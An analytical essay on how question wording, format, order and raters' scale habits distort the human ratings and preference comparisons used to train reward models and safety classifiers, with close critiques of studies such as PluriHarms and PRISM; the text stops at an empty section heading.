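# Elicitation bias and rater normalisation in human value data for AI alignment

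## From personal judgements to rules for an AI system

Human value data are records of what people judge to be harmful, helpful, fair or right. AI developers collect them to train, test and restrict their systems, because nobody can write down in advance which answers are acceptable in every case. Developers ask people, known as raters, to judge a limited number of examples. A model or a written rule then extends those judgements to cases that no rater has seen.

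A rater's recorded answer depends on the rater's view, the wording of the question and the rater's habits with a scale. Elicitation is the procedure that produces a judgement: the question, the answer format, the order of the items and the setting. Elicitation bias is a systematic difference, caused by this procedure, between the recorded answer and the view the person holds. Normalisation is any transformation of the scores meant to make them comparable across raters. Elicitation bias and normalisation matter because a few points on a scale can determine whether a system blocks a text.

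### The judgements and their uses

For a harm rating, the rater gives a number for how harmful something is. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 raters scored each of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle at the harmless end and a question about how to traffic children across borders at the harmful end. In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one without scoring either. For a moral dilemma, the rater reads about a case in which somebody loses something whichever option is chosen, and says what one ought to do. For a fairness judgement, the rater considers whether a rule or an outcome treats people acceptably, for instance whether a lender's software may turn down one group more often than another.

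Pairwise comparisons are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. Raters then compare the model's answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. This training usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links the difference between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favour answers that score well. No rater looks at these new answers, so the training depends on whatever the reward model has learned from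 the raters, including their quirks.

Training can discard some of the information in raters' judgements. In early work by Anthropic, raters marked their choice on an eight-step scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. According to Lambert, training still reduced this to a binary signal of which answer they preferred. Lambert also lists as an open question whether professional raters, who work from detailed instructions, follow those instructions or their own values.

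Preference data no longer comes only from human judgements. Lambert reports that academic studies find comparisons made by AI models about as useful as human ones, while the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders can rarely examine that data. As of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

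Harm ratings are used to build safety classifiers, which are models that read a request or a draft answer and either let it through or stop it. Li and colleagues object that developers often treat harm as a yes-or-no matter, and that safety datasets contain too many clear cases and too few doubtful ones. In their own data, raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the harm range, where a classifier's cutoff has to fall.

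Judgements can also become rules in a written policy. Liao, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, gathered principles from members of the public and trained a language model on the result. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used public input less directly, by having about 1,000 people in 19 countries each rank four candidate answers to a series of prompts. The company compared their rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and found roughly 80% agreement. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated procedure turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, and the company adopted some and shelved others. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what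 they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes the document as a shared framework for training and evaluation, so participants' rankings may influence a model through amendments to the Spec.

### What researchers mean by values

Most of the research behind these methods does not say what a value is. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four heavily cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treat values as a central concern. Two members of the team read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it. The team found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, yet 90% treat values as measurable. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, and 91% name no particular group of people whose values the system should follow.

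These percentages also come from raters' judgements, which were not very reliable. Pairs of readers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.22. The audit's figures on rater numbers are even less reliable, because they contradict each other. It reports that only 29 of the 94 papers state how many raters took part, but also that 77% of the papers with human raters omit the number. If both figures were right, there would be about 126 papers with human raters, more than the whole sample. The broad finding that many papers omit this detail is probably still correct. The team also considered a graded scale for its own questions but dropped it over concerns about calibration, the same problem that arises with harm ratings.

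*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a separate review of 172 articles, supports the main point. It found that when articles defined value alignment at all, the definitions were "diverse and often shallow". The review relied on a single reader and covers articles only up to November 2023, but it used a different search and method from the audit.

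Some researchers have described the target of alignment carefully. The 2022 OpenAI paper that brought RLHF to instruction-following models, which Smart and colleagues quote, describes its target as "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly OpenAI's own raters and researchers. That wording leaves open how a stated preference relates to a value, or even to a settled preference.

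### The chain from view to cut-off

Several steps lie between a person's conviction and a system's behaviour. A rater may or may not hold a view about an answer, but gives a response when asked, and this is recorded as a score. An analyst may rescale the score to allow for how that rater uses the scale, which gives a normalised score. An aggregation rule, such as the mean or a count of objections, then combines many raters' scores into one. Finally, a cut-off sets the combined score or number of objections at which the system acts, for example by blocking a text.

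Few systems make all six links (view, question, recorded score, normalised score, combined score, cut-off) explicit. A standard reward model combines scores without a separate step for doing so, because the developer fits one function to everybody's choices at once, without accounting for who made each choice. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), leaves open whether such a model should aim at an average over everyone, a score for each subgroup or person, or some aggregate that is robust to differences between them.

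Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF relies on three assumptions. Each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the answers recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They write that researchers have debated how to combine answers far more than whether the recorded answers are preferences in the first place. That second question comes first logically, because averaging answers that express no view does not produce one. Ghafouri and colleagues expect the assumptions to hold reasonably well where one answer is plainly better than the other. Problems arise in contested and value-laden cases, for which developers most need human judgement.

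An invented example illustrates the later links. Raters A, B and C score the harm of four answers, W, X, Y and Z, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). The system blocks an answer if its mean score exceeds 50.

| | W | X | Y | Z | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | none |
| B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | X, Y, Z |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Y, Z |
| Mean of all three | 20 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 73.3 | Y, Z |

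If A were the only rater, the system would block nothing. With B alone, it would block three answers and allow W, which scores exactly 50. With all three raters, it blocks Y and Z. The raters disagree only about where on the scale the answers belong, and they never contradict one another about which of two answers is worse. Each of B's scores is A's plus 40, so A and B put all four answers in the same order with the same gaps. C sorts the answers into only two classes, which also fit that order.

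Severity is a rater's tendency to score all items harshly or mildly. Higher scores mean more harm here, so B looks like the severe rater. But the twelve scores are also consistent with B sincerely believing that X, Y and Z are too harmful to show to anyone, and A thinking all four items are fine.

### Why one person's 70 is not another's

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed classifying scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. An ordinal scale, such as his standard example of mineral hardness, records only order, so any transformation that preserves the order is allowed. On an interval scale, equal differences also represent equal amounts, so the only changes allowed are multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding another constant: x′ = ax + b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way.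 Both have an arbitrary zero, so it makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as warm as 10.

If A's scores are only ordinal, then the scores 10, 20, 30, 40 hold the same information as 1, 2, 3, 99, yet a system that relied on A alone would block Z in the second version and nothing in the first. A mean depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, so Stevens warned that means of ordinal data are wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. He did not want to ban them, because they often lead to useful results. Statisticians have disputed his classification of scales ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its modern users ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. It is safer to use the classification to consider what can be learned from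 a set of scores than to decide which calculations are permitted.

Even if every rater used a perfect interval scale, their scores might not be comparable, because each rater may have a different a and a different b. Averaging B's 70 with another rater's 70 may be like averaging 70 degrees Fahrenheit, a mild day, with 70 degrees Celsius, which is hot enough to scald. The size of the unit matters as well as the starting point. If C had written 50 wherever C wrote 100, C's order and relative gaps would be unchanged, but the mean for Y would drop from 66.7 to exactly 50 and the system would block only Z.

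Real raters seem to differ in this way. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers, and modelled each score as a slope times the reward model's score, plus an offset. With one slope and one offset for all 1,394 raters, predictions of held-out scores had a root mean square error of 25.5 points out of 100. Fitting a slope and offset for each rater, pulled part of the way towards the average, reduced the error to 23.3, an improvement of 8.6%. The same procedure gave an improvement of 9.7% on the PluriHarms harm ratings. The differences are therefore systematic, and most of the gain came from raters' offsets rather than their slopes, but much variation remains after the correction. A high offset also does not prove that a rater merely tends to give high numbers, since a rater with stricter convictions would have one too.

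Anchors such as the two example questions in PluriHarms help at the ends of the scale. Li and colleagues told their raters to place requests between those ends according to their own values and judgement, so two people can accept both anchors and still mean different things by a rating of 70.

### The economist's form of the problem

Economists ran into this difficulty in the nineteenth century. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If the person also has consistent preferences between gambles, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers are also meaningful, but the zero and the unit are still arbitrary. The essay *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives the example of one function that assigns 0, 1 and 3 to three outcomes and another that assigns −1, 1 and 5. Both describe the same preferences, because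 each number in the second is twice the corresponding number in the first, minus one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Choice Theory* makes the general point that when we can scale and shift each person's function separately without losing information, there is no common scale across people. Preferences alone therefore cannot show whether an outcome matters more to one person than to another.

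Different rules require different comparisons between people. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that a sum of utilities needs a common unit but no common zero, because adding a constant to one person's numbers never changes which option has the largest total. A rule that prioritises the worst-off person requires comparing levels instead. A mean with a fixed cut-off needs both a common unit and a common zero. With only A and B, the four means are 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the system blocks Z. Adding 40 to each of A's scores does not change A's preferences, but the system then blocks X, Y and Z.

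The seriousness of this problem has been in dispute since 1871, when the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that "no common denominator of feeling seems to be possible". Harsanyi thought that economists and philosophers had greatly exaggerated the problem for the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life. We often misjudge what something means to another person, especially one from a very different culture, but the possibility of error does not make these judgements meaningless. Ratings also carry more information than bare preferences, because raters answer a worded question, sometimes on a scale with anchors.

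However, agreement between people is weaker evidence of a common scale than it looks. Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability*, proved that two people can come to agree completely on whose preference is stronger without truly comparing utilities. One of them only has to adopt the other's ordering and adjust their view of the other person to fit. Raters who have trained together until they all score a given answer 70 may likewise have settled on a convention.

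## How the question, its format and the moment change the answer

Raters A, B and C in the earlier example each held a view of all four answers, but some real raters respond without having a view, some form one while reading, and some would have responded differently if the question had come in another form or on another day. Normalisation cannot correct for this, because it only rescales the scores that raters gave.

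### Answers without a settled view

Ghafouri and colleagues trace this problem in survey research back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was low, and many people answered as if at random. Such answers are called non-attitudes. They come from people who have no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Non-attitudes do not predict what people do or how they answer related questions. Even well-informed people give them on matters they have never considered.

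In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described constructed preferences, which people form when they have relevant concerns but no ready-made ranking of the options. They assemble a judgement from whatever comes to mind, which depends partly on how the question is worded. People choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same fact. In preference reversals, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1971, people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the option they turned down.

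A developer should treat weak preferences and non-attitudes differently. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on it. Someone with a non-attitude has no preference to recover. Asking again can reveal both cases, but not a stable difference in interpretation. If one rater always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will pass every consistency check.

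### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Most preference datasets cannot reveal inconsistency, because raters seldom see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two that contain near-repeats, PRISM (chatbot scores) and PluriHarms (harm ratings). They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are alike when the texts have similar meanings. They then paired items that the same rater had scored and whose similarity was at least 0.9 (PRISM) or 0.7 (PluriHarms), where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

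The PluriHarms figure for rater inconsistency is too high. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests, and the team judged that the requests in four of those pairs differ in how harmful they are. One of the four combines a question about winning the trust of children under 12 with a question about teenagers. A careful rater should score such requests differently. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations the rater gave the more harmful request the higher score, as the team expected.

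The three pairs that ask for the same thing in different words give a fairer estimate. In these pairs, 29.2% of observations differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average scores across raters for the two versions were 79.6 and 64.7, so part of the gap is a shared effect of wording. Whether the pairs are equivalent is also debatable, since a single researcher decided which ones were.

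The PRISM figure is harder to interpret. In a robustness check with a much larger pool of pairs, the team found a rate of about 55% at the same minimum similarity. The paper also gives an average gap of 23.7 points across the original 683 pairs. If four-fifths of those pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 on average, which seems unlikely. But the 55% is not a reliable estimate either, because it hardly changes whether the minimum similarity is 0.60 or 1.00. This suggests that many pairs compare different answers to the same prompt. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers, and it is not inconsistent for a rater to score different answers differently.

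The better evidence is 44 cases in which a rater scored the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The team sorted the cases by what it thought had gone wrong.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting and a polite reply: 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
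| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 |

These cases show that raters can give identical material very different scores, but not how often this happens, because the team chose them for their inconsistency and does not report how many repeated items received steady scores. The labels are also partly circular, because the coders asked whether anybody could plausibly hold a preference about the content. All 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were therefore labelled non-attitudes. But a rater who scored a thank-you exchange at 100 and later at 50 may have been judging the conversation that led up to it.

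### Do consistent raters see more harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency has a direction, with the more consistent raters in PluriHarms judging requests to be more harmful. For this they needed a measure that covers every rater. They sorted the requests into harm themes and, for each rater and theme, computed a ratio:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

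A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme vary as much as a random selection would. Most raters averaged below 1, so their scores had some structure. The more consistent half of raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and mean harm score was −0.65.

A ceiling effect could produce such a correlation even if every rater were consistent. Scores near 100 have little room to vary, so a strict rater's scores for harmful requests cluster there. Dividing by the rater's own variance can fail to correct for this, as an invented example shows. Two raters score five harmless requests and five violent ones, and both give the harmless ones 0. The milder rater gives the violent ones 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The stricter rater finds each of them 30 points worse, but the scale stops at 100, so the recorded scores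 are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100.

| | Variance within the violent theme | Variance of all ten scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder rater | 200 | 1,325 | 0.15 |
| Stricter rater | 64 | 2,241 | 0.03 |

The two raters differ only in severity, but the stricter one looks about five times as consistent. The division widens this gap here, because the harmless requests at 0 and the violent ones near 100 inflate the stricter rater's overall variance.

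The published data partly fit this explanation. For the pair about executives at Goldman Sachs, where the mean score was 6, only 5% of observations were strongly inconsistent, as expected if scores crowd at the end of the scale. For the two equivalent pairs with means between 48 and 80, the rate was 22% to 24%, so scores well up the scale can still vary considerably. Crowding at the bottom would also make mild raters look consistent on harmless themes, and the net effect depends on the mix of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues do not discuss ceiling effects. They could check for them by comparing raters with the same mean score, or by simulating perfectly steady raters of different severity and measuring the resulting correlation.

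The ratio has a more basic problem. A theme contains both mild and grave requests, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will have a high variance, while one who scores every violent request at 100 will look perfectly consistent.

This affects the paper's best-known result, that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The team repeatedly drew five raters per request and took the majority verdict at a cut-off of 50. The appendix reports that verdicts flipped for 17 requests when the team drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when it drew only from the less consistent half. If the denominator is all 150 requests in PluriHarms, 17 is 11.3% and the two counts together are 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% may combine both filters. The abstract also attributes a 13-point shift to filtering, but that is the gap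 between the two halves, and dropping one half would move the overall mean by about half as much. If the ceiling explains part of the correlation, a filter meant for quality control removes lenient raters, and some verdicts flip because different people are deciding.

Some researchers would handle the inconsistency with a richer statistical model that has noise terms for each rater and item. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a non-attitude and a constructed preference need different treatment, and that a single noise distribution would blur the difference between them. They add that ordinary noise models work badly for errors that lean towards permissiveness, but this point depends on the disputed correlation.

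Others suspect that the inconsistencies come from inattention. The team replies that they persist among raters who pass attention checks and score clear items consistently. Carelessness alone therefore doesn't explain them, although a rater can pass a check and still skim a later item. The team suspects that the rater who gave 47 to a mere echo had not read it.

The team calculates that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. It recommends 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items in between. It acknowledges that human feedback may matter less as developers turn to other training signals, but notes that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still rely on it. It also says nobody knows whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model.

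### The same dilemma on different days

People also waver over questions they take seriously. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed features such as the years of life each patient would gain, their dependants and their time on the waiting list. The team asked participants to complete ten sessions of 60 pairs over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, three of them easy and three meant to be controversial. The team shuffled the sides and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to notice. The analysis covers participants who gave at least half of the requested answers, 19 in one study and 52 in another.

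The team measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their more frequent choice. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score a little over 50%. In the larger study, stability was at least 99% on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% on the controversial ones. In the smaller study, it ranged from 90% to 95% on the three harder pairs. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

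A developer who asks each question once would face more instability than these percentages suggest. Given the averages and spreads in the larger study, a person asked twice about the same controversial case would give different answers roughly one time in five.

Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. For each controversial case, they took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 in one case). A pop-up window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The closeness of the two patients in priority explains more. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used the weights to compute a priority score for each patient. The closer the two patients' scores, the less stable the choice (a rank correlation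 of 0.54). Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the inconsistent answers also went into the estimates and pulled the scores together.

Somebody with settled principles may still find two patients equally deserving and choose one today and the other tomorrow. This wavering reflects a real balance of considerations, unlike scoring a greeting at random. The choice still matters to the patients, and it matters to a developer because close cases give the most information about where a person draws the line.

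Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models from different sessions of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, compared with about 88% for simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule. Models of different people agreed 73% to 75% of the time, so people agreed with themselves only somewhat more than with other people. The samples were small and mostly American, and participants had no stake in the outcome.

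### Wording, order and answer options

Survey methodologists divide answering into four steps: understanding the question, searching memory, forming a judgement and fitting it to the available options. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) applies this account to people who rate data for AI. A rater can misread a term at the first step or find no suitable option at the last. In between, many people satisfice, settling for the first acceptable answer to save effort. Shortcuts become more common as a survey goes on and people tire. Some respondents say yes to yes-or-no questions whatever the content, a habit called acquiescence. Others learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions and start saying no.

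Small changes in layout can change the data. In a 2023 experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, raters judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Raters who answered the two questions on separate screens reported more of both than raters who saw them together on one screen, and models trained on the two-screen labels performed better. This fits the survey finding that people skim lists of options but consider separate questions properly. However, acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes regardless of the question, would also raise the rates, so better attention may not explain all of the increase.

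The order in which raters see items can shift their ratings in two opposite directions. A very hateful post can make the next one seem milder (a contrast effect) or worse (an assimilation effect). Eckman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which raters flagged fewer tweets as they went along, but its design could not separate fatigue from learning or contrast. One rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a contrast effect, a tendency to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row.

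Order effects can be small and affect only some questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey on AI regulation that presented blocks on the workplace, policing and warfare in random order. Compared with the first block a person saw, the estimated preference for government authority was 0.040 higher in the second and 0.029 higher in the third. The preference for international governance rose only in the third block, by 0.028. The weight people put on safety did not change significantly.

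What raters think about just before answering can also affect their answers. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 raters completed a step that drew on their lived experience before judging harm, while 44 raters in a control group did not. The first group gave a higher mean harm rating (3.12 against 2.78) and disagreed more with one another about each item. They also differed from the control group about which group of people a text targeted. Reflection may have helped them recall relevant knowledge that raters normally leave unused, or it may have primed them to find harm. The ratings fit both explanations, but the increase would be an elicitation bias only under the second.

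A developer can show the items to each rater in a different random order. This spreads order effects out without removing them, and it does not prevent a rater's judgments from changing from one day to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two raters marked passages from research papers as annoying or not. On 80 hidden repeats, one kept the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second rater found 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day, with no drift within either batch. Random order protects comparisons between kinds of passage from these day-to-day changes, but it does not protect the overall rate, which a system with a fixed cut-off depends on.

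Many rating tasks offer no way to decline to answer, and the evidence on adding one is mixed. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a "don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers in opinion surveys. Eckman and colleagues cite a labelling experiment in which fewer than 3% of raters chose it and the overall distribution stayed the same. Labelling a tweet may be easier than judging a policy, or paid workers may fear that "don't know" looks like poor work. Low use of the option is weak evidence that the other raters had a view, since the person who scored a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 gave a number each time. The option can still be informative. In another study that Eckman and colleagues describe, raters marked themselves uncertain more often for some kinds of text, and the trained model performed poorly on the same kinds.

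### Ratings against rankings

Rating two answers separately can favour a different answer from comparing them directly, though the two methods ought to agree. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen raters scored answers individually from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. Four people judged each item in each format. When the team converted the ratings into rankings, the two formats disagreed 59% of the time.

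Most of the disagreements between the two formats involved a tie. In 45% of all comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties are likely on a seven-point scale, and 41% of the rating comparisons ended in one. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all comparisons, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner. Different people did the rating and the ranking, so the experiment does not show how often raters contradict themselves. Even within the ranking task, a fourth rater matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. Much of the disagreement between formats may therefore be disagreement between people.

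Bansal and colleagues asked some raters for their reasons and also found signs of a real format effect. In one example, raters who compared two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored the answers separately marked the denser one down for straying from the instructions. Raters notice the differences between answers when they see them side by side, and are more inclined to check an answer against the task when they see it alone. This resembles the preference reversals reported in 1971.

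The choice of format also influenced which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its rankings, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. Human judges compared the selected answers with those of a stronger model. When the judges ranked answers, the rankings-trained model's selections raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over unselected answers, against 5.3 for the ratings-trained model. When the judges gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. This last difference is too small to conclude that the ratings-trained model was better, but the large advantage of the rankings-trained model had disappeared.

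### Asking people what others would judge

One remedy is to ask people what others will say instead of what they themselves think. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, tried this with 1,590 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants read short statements on subjects such as abortion and gun control and rated from 0 to 1 whether each was an argument, regardless of whether they agreed with it. Members of each party were more willing to recognise their own side's statements as arguments. Participants then gave an interval in which they expected the average answer of a large group, half Democrats and half Republicans, to fall. The researchers took the midpoint as the person's belief.

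In the main experiment, the gap between the parties' median answers fell from 0.15 to 0.02 on statements with a Democratic slant, and from 0.14 to 0.01 on those with a Republican slant. In a smaller second experiment, the gaps fell from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.01. Paying people for accurate and narrow intervals made no noticeable difference.

A smaller gap alone does not mean better answers, because requiring everyone to answer 0.5 would close it completely. In the second experiment, Jakobsen and colleagues asked for separate predictions about each party. Participants moved their answers in opposite directions, which suggests they were not just choosing the middle of the scale. But they exaggerated the other side's bias. On Democratic statements, the true average was around 0.7, while the average belief was below 0.6.

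With fewer than 19 raters per item, the average of raters' beliefs about other people's judgements was closer to the whole group's average judgement than the average of their own judgements was. Most labelling projects have fewer than 19 raters per item. With more raters, it was better to ask people for their own judgement. When all the raters came from one party, asking for beliefs remained better up to about 40 raters.

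The task was to recognise an argument, which means applying a definition, and the team chose statements on which it already knew the parties would differ. Nobody has shown that the method works for judgements of harm or fairness. For those, a rater's prediction would be a forecast of public opinion rather than a personal judgement, sometimes influenced by stereotypes of the other side. It would also miss the objection of a small group whose view few others can predict. A developer can ask raters for both their own judgement and their prediction, keep the judgement, and use the gap between the two as a warning that an item divides people.

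### Training raters to answer as the model assumes

The other remedy adapts the rater to the algorithm. Every method that learns from comparisons assumes a preference model, a rule for how people's goals determine their choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could bring people's choices closer to such a rule. Participants compared two short stretches of driving from a simple game in which each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and the goal earns 50. The partial-return model assumes that people prefer the stretch that collects more points, while the regret model assumes that they prefer the one that departs less from the best possible play.

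The two models can conflict. Suppose the car starts three moves from the goal. On one path it makes two moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, for a total of 0 points. On the other it makes two moves towards the goal and picks up no coins, for a total of −2. Partial return favours the first path. But that path leaves the car five moves from the goal, so the best final score is 45, while the second still allows 47, the best score available from the start. The regrets are 2 and 0, so the regret model favours the second path. Each model turns the difference between its totals for the two paths into a probability of choice, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

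Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. In the first, they displayed each path's points (its partial return) or its regret beside it, and choices moved significantly towards whichever quantity people saw. This works only if the developer already knows the goals the method is supposed to discover. In the second, they taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the quantities. Choices again moved towards the taught model, but only the training in partial return carried over to a new game. The team suspects that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game tired people, and those participants reported more trouble concentrating. A closer fit also did not always improve the algorithm's results. In the original game, the rewards it learned from people trained in partial return led to comparatively poor driving.

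The third intervention changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others read "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, the question about immediate outcomes shifted answers slightly but significantly towards partial return, but the question about decision-making did not shift them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to favour a third model significantly shifted answers towards the regret model instead.

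The team says that it changes only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. In the game this is true because the experimenters told everyone what each coin and move was worth, so they could check the learned rewards against the known ones. Raters have no such set values for political neutrality or cruelty. If Slovic was right that people form some preferences while answering, then training people how to answer helps to shape those preferences. Raters may also try to influence the system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed that their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

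Some steering is unavoidable, because every question directs attention to something. The two wordings in the driving game ask about different things, and both are worth knowing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was still a poor decision. A developer who states which question the raters answered is still measuring something definite. Drilling raters in a formula because the algorithm needs it is closer to shaping their values. A better fit afterwards does not show whether the answers reflect their values, since the drill would improve the fit whatever they valued. Better evidence would come from asking the same people again weeks later, in another format and without the formula, and from asking whether they endorse what the trained system does.

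## Scale habits and real differences of conviction

Two raters can hold the same settled view and understand the question in the same way, yet give different numbers because they use the rating scale differently. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* cites the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, who defined response bias as a systematic tendency to answer on some basis other than the content of the question. But raters also differ in what they believe, so a developer who tries to correct for response styles may also remove real differences of belief from the data.

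### Five habits

In an invented example, four raters hold the same view of answers J, K, L and M. They score how harmful each answer is from 0 to 100. One of them, the plain rater, uses the scale evenly, while the other three each have one habit in how they use it.

| Rater | J | K | L | M | Blocked if above 50 | Blocked if above 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | L, M | M |
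| Severe | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | K, L, M | L, M |
| Central | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | L, M | none |
| Extreme | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | L, M | L, M |

A severe rater adds 20 points to every score. A central rater, who keeps to the middle of the scale, halves each score's distance from 50. An extreme rater, who uses the ends, pushes each score to 0 or 100. With a cut-off at 50, only severity changes what the system blocks. With a cut-off at 70, the central rater looks lenient and the extreme rater looks strict, even though neither rater is lenient or strict. Extreme raters also influence a mean more, since one rater in a panel of five who moves from 0 to 100 shifts it by 20 points.

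An acquiescent rater, who says yes whatever the content, might agree that an answer is harmful and later agree that the same answer is safe to publish. If every question asks whether something is harmful, this rater looks severe. A developer can detect the habit by having half of the questions ask whether something is safe instead.

A halo effect occurs when one striking feature affects judgements of separate qualities. A rater who finds a comment deeply insulting might also give it a high score for violence, even though it contains no threat.

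Raters' habits take other forms when they choose labels instead of numbers. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a rater's general readiness to attach several emotions to a text from a tendency to merge particular neighbouring emotions. It warns against treating either as a stable personality trait. One rater in that dataset seemed to disagree with the others partly because of leaving most items unlabelled. An analyst who records "no", "cannot tell" and a missing answer in the same way will mistake missing answers for disagreement.

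### Scale use across cultures

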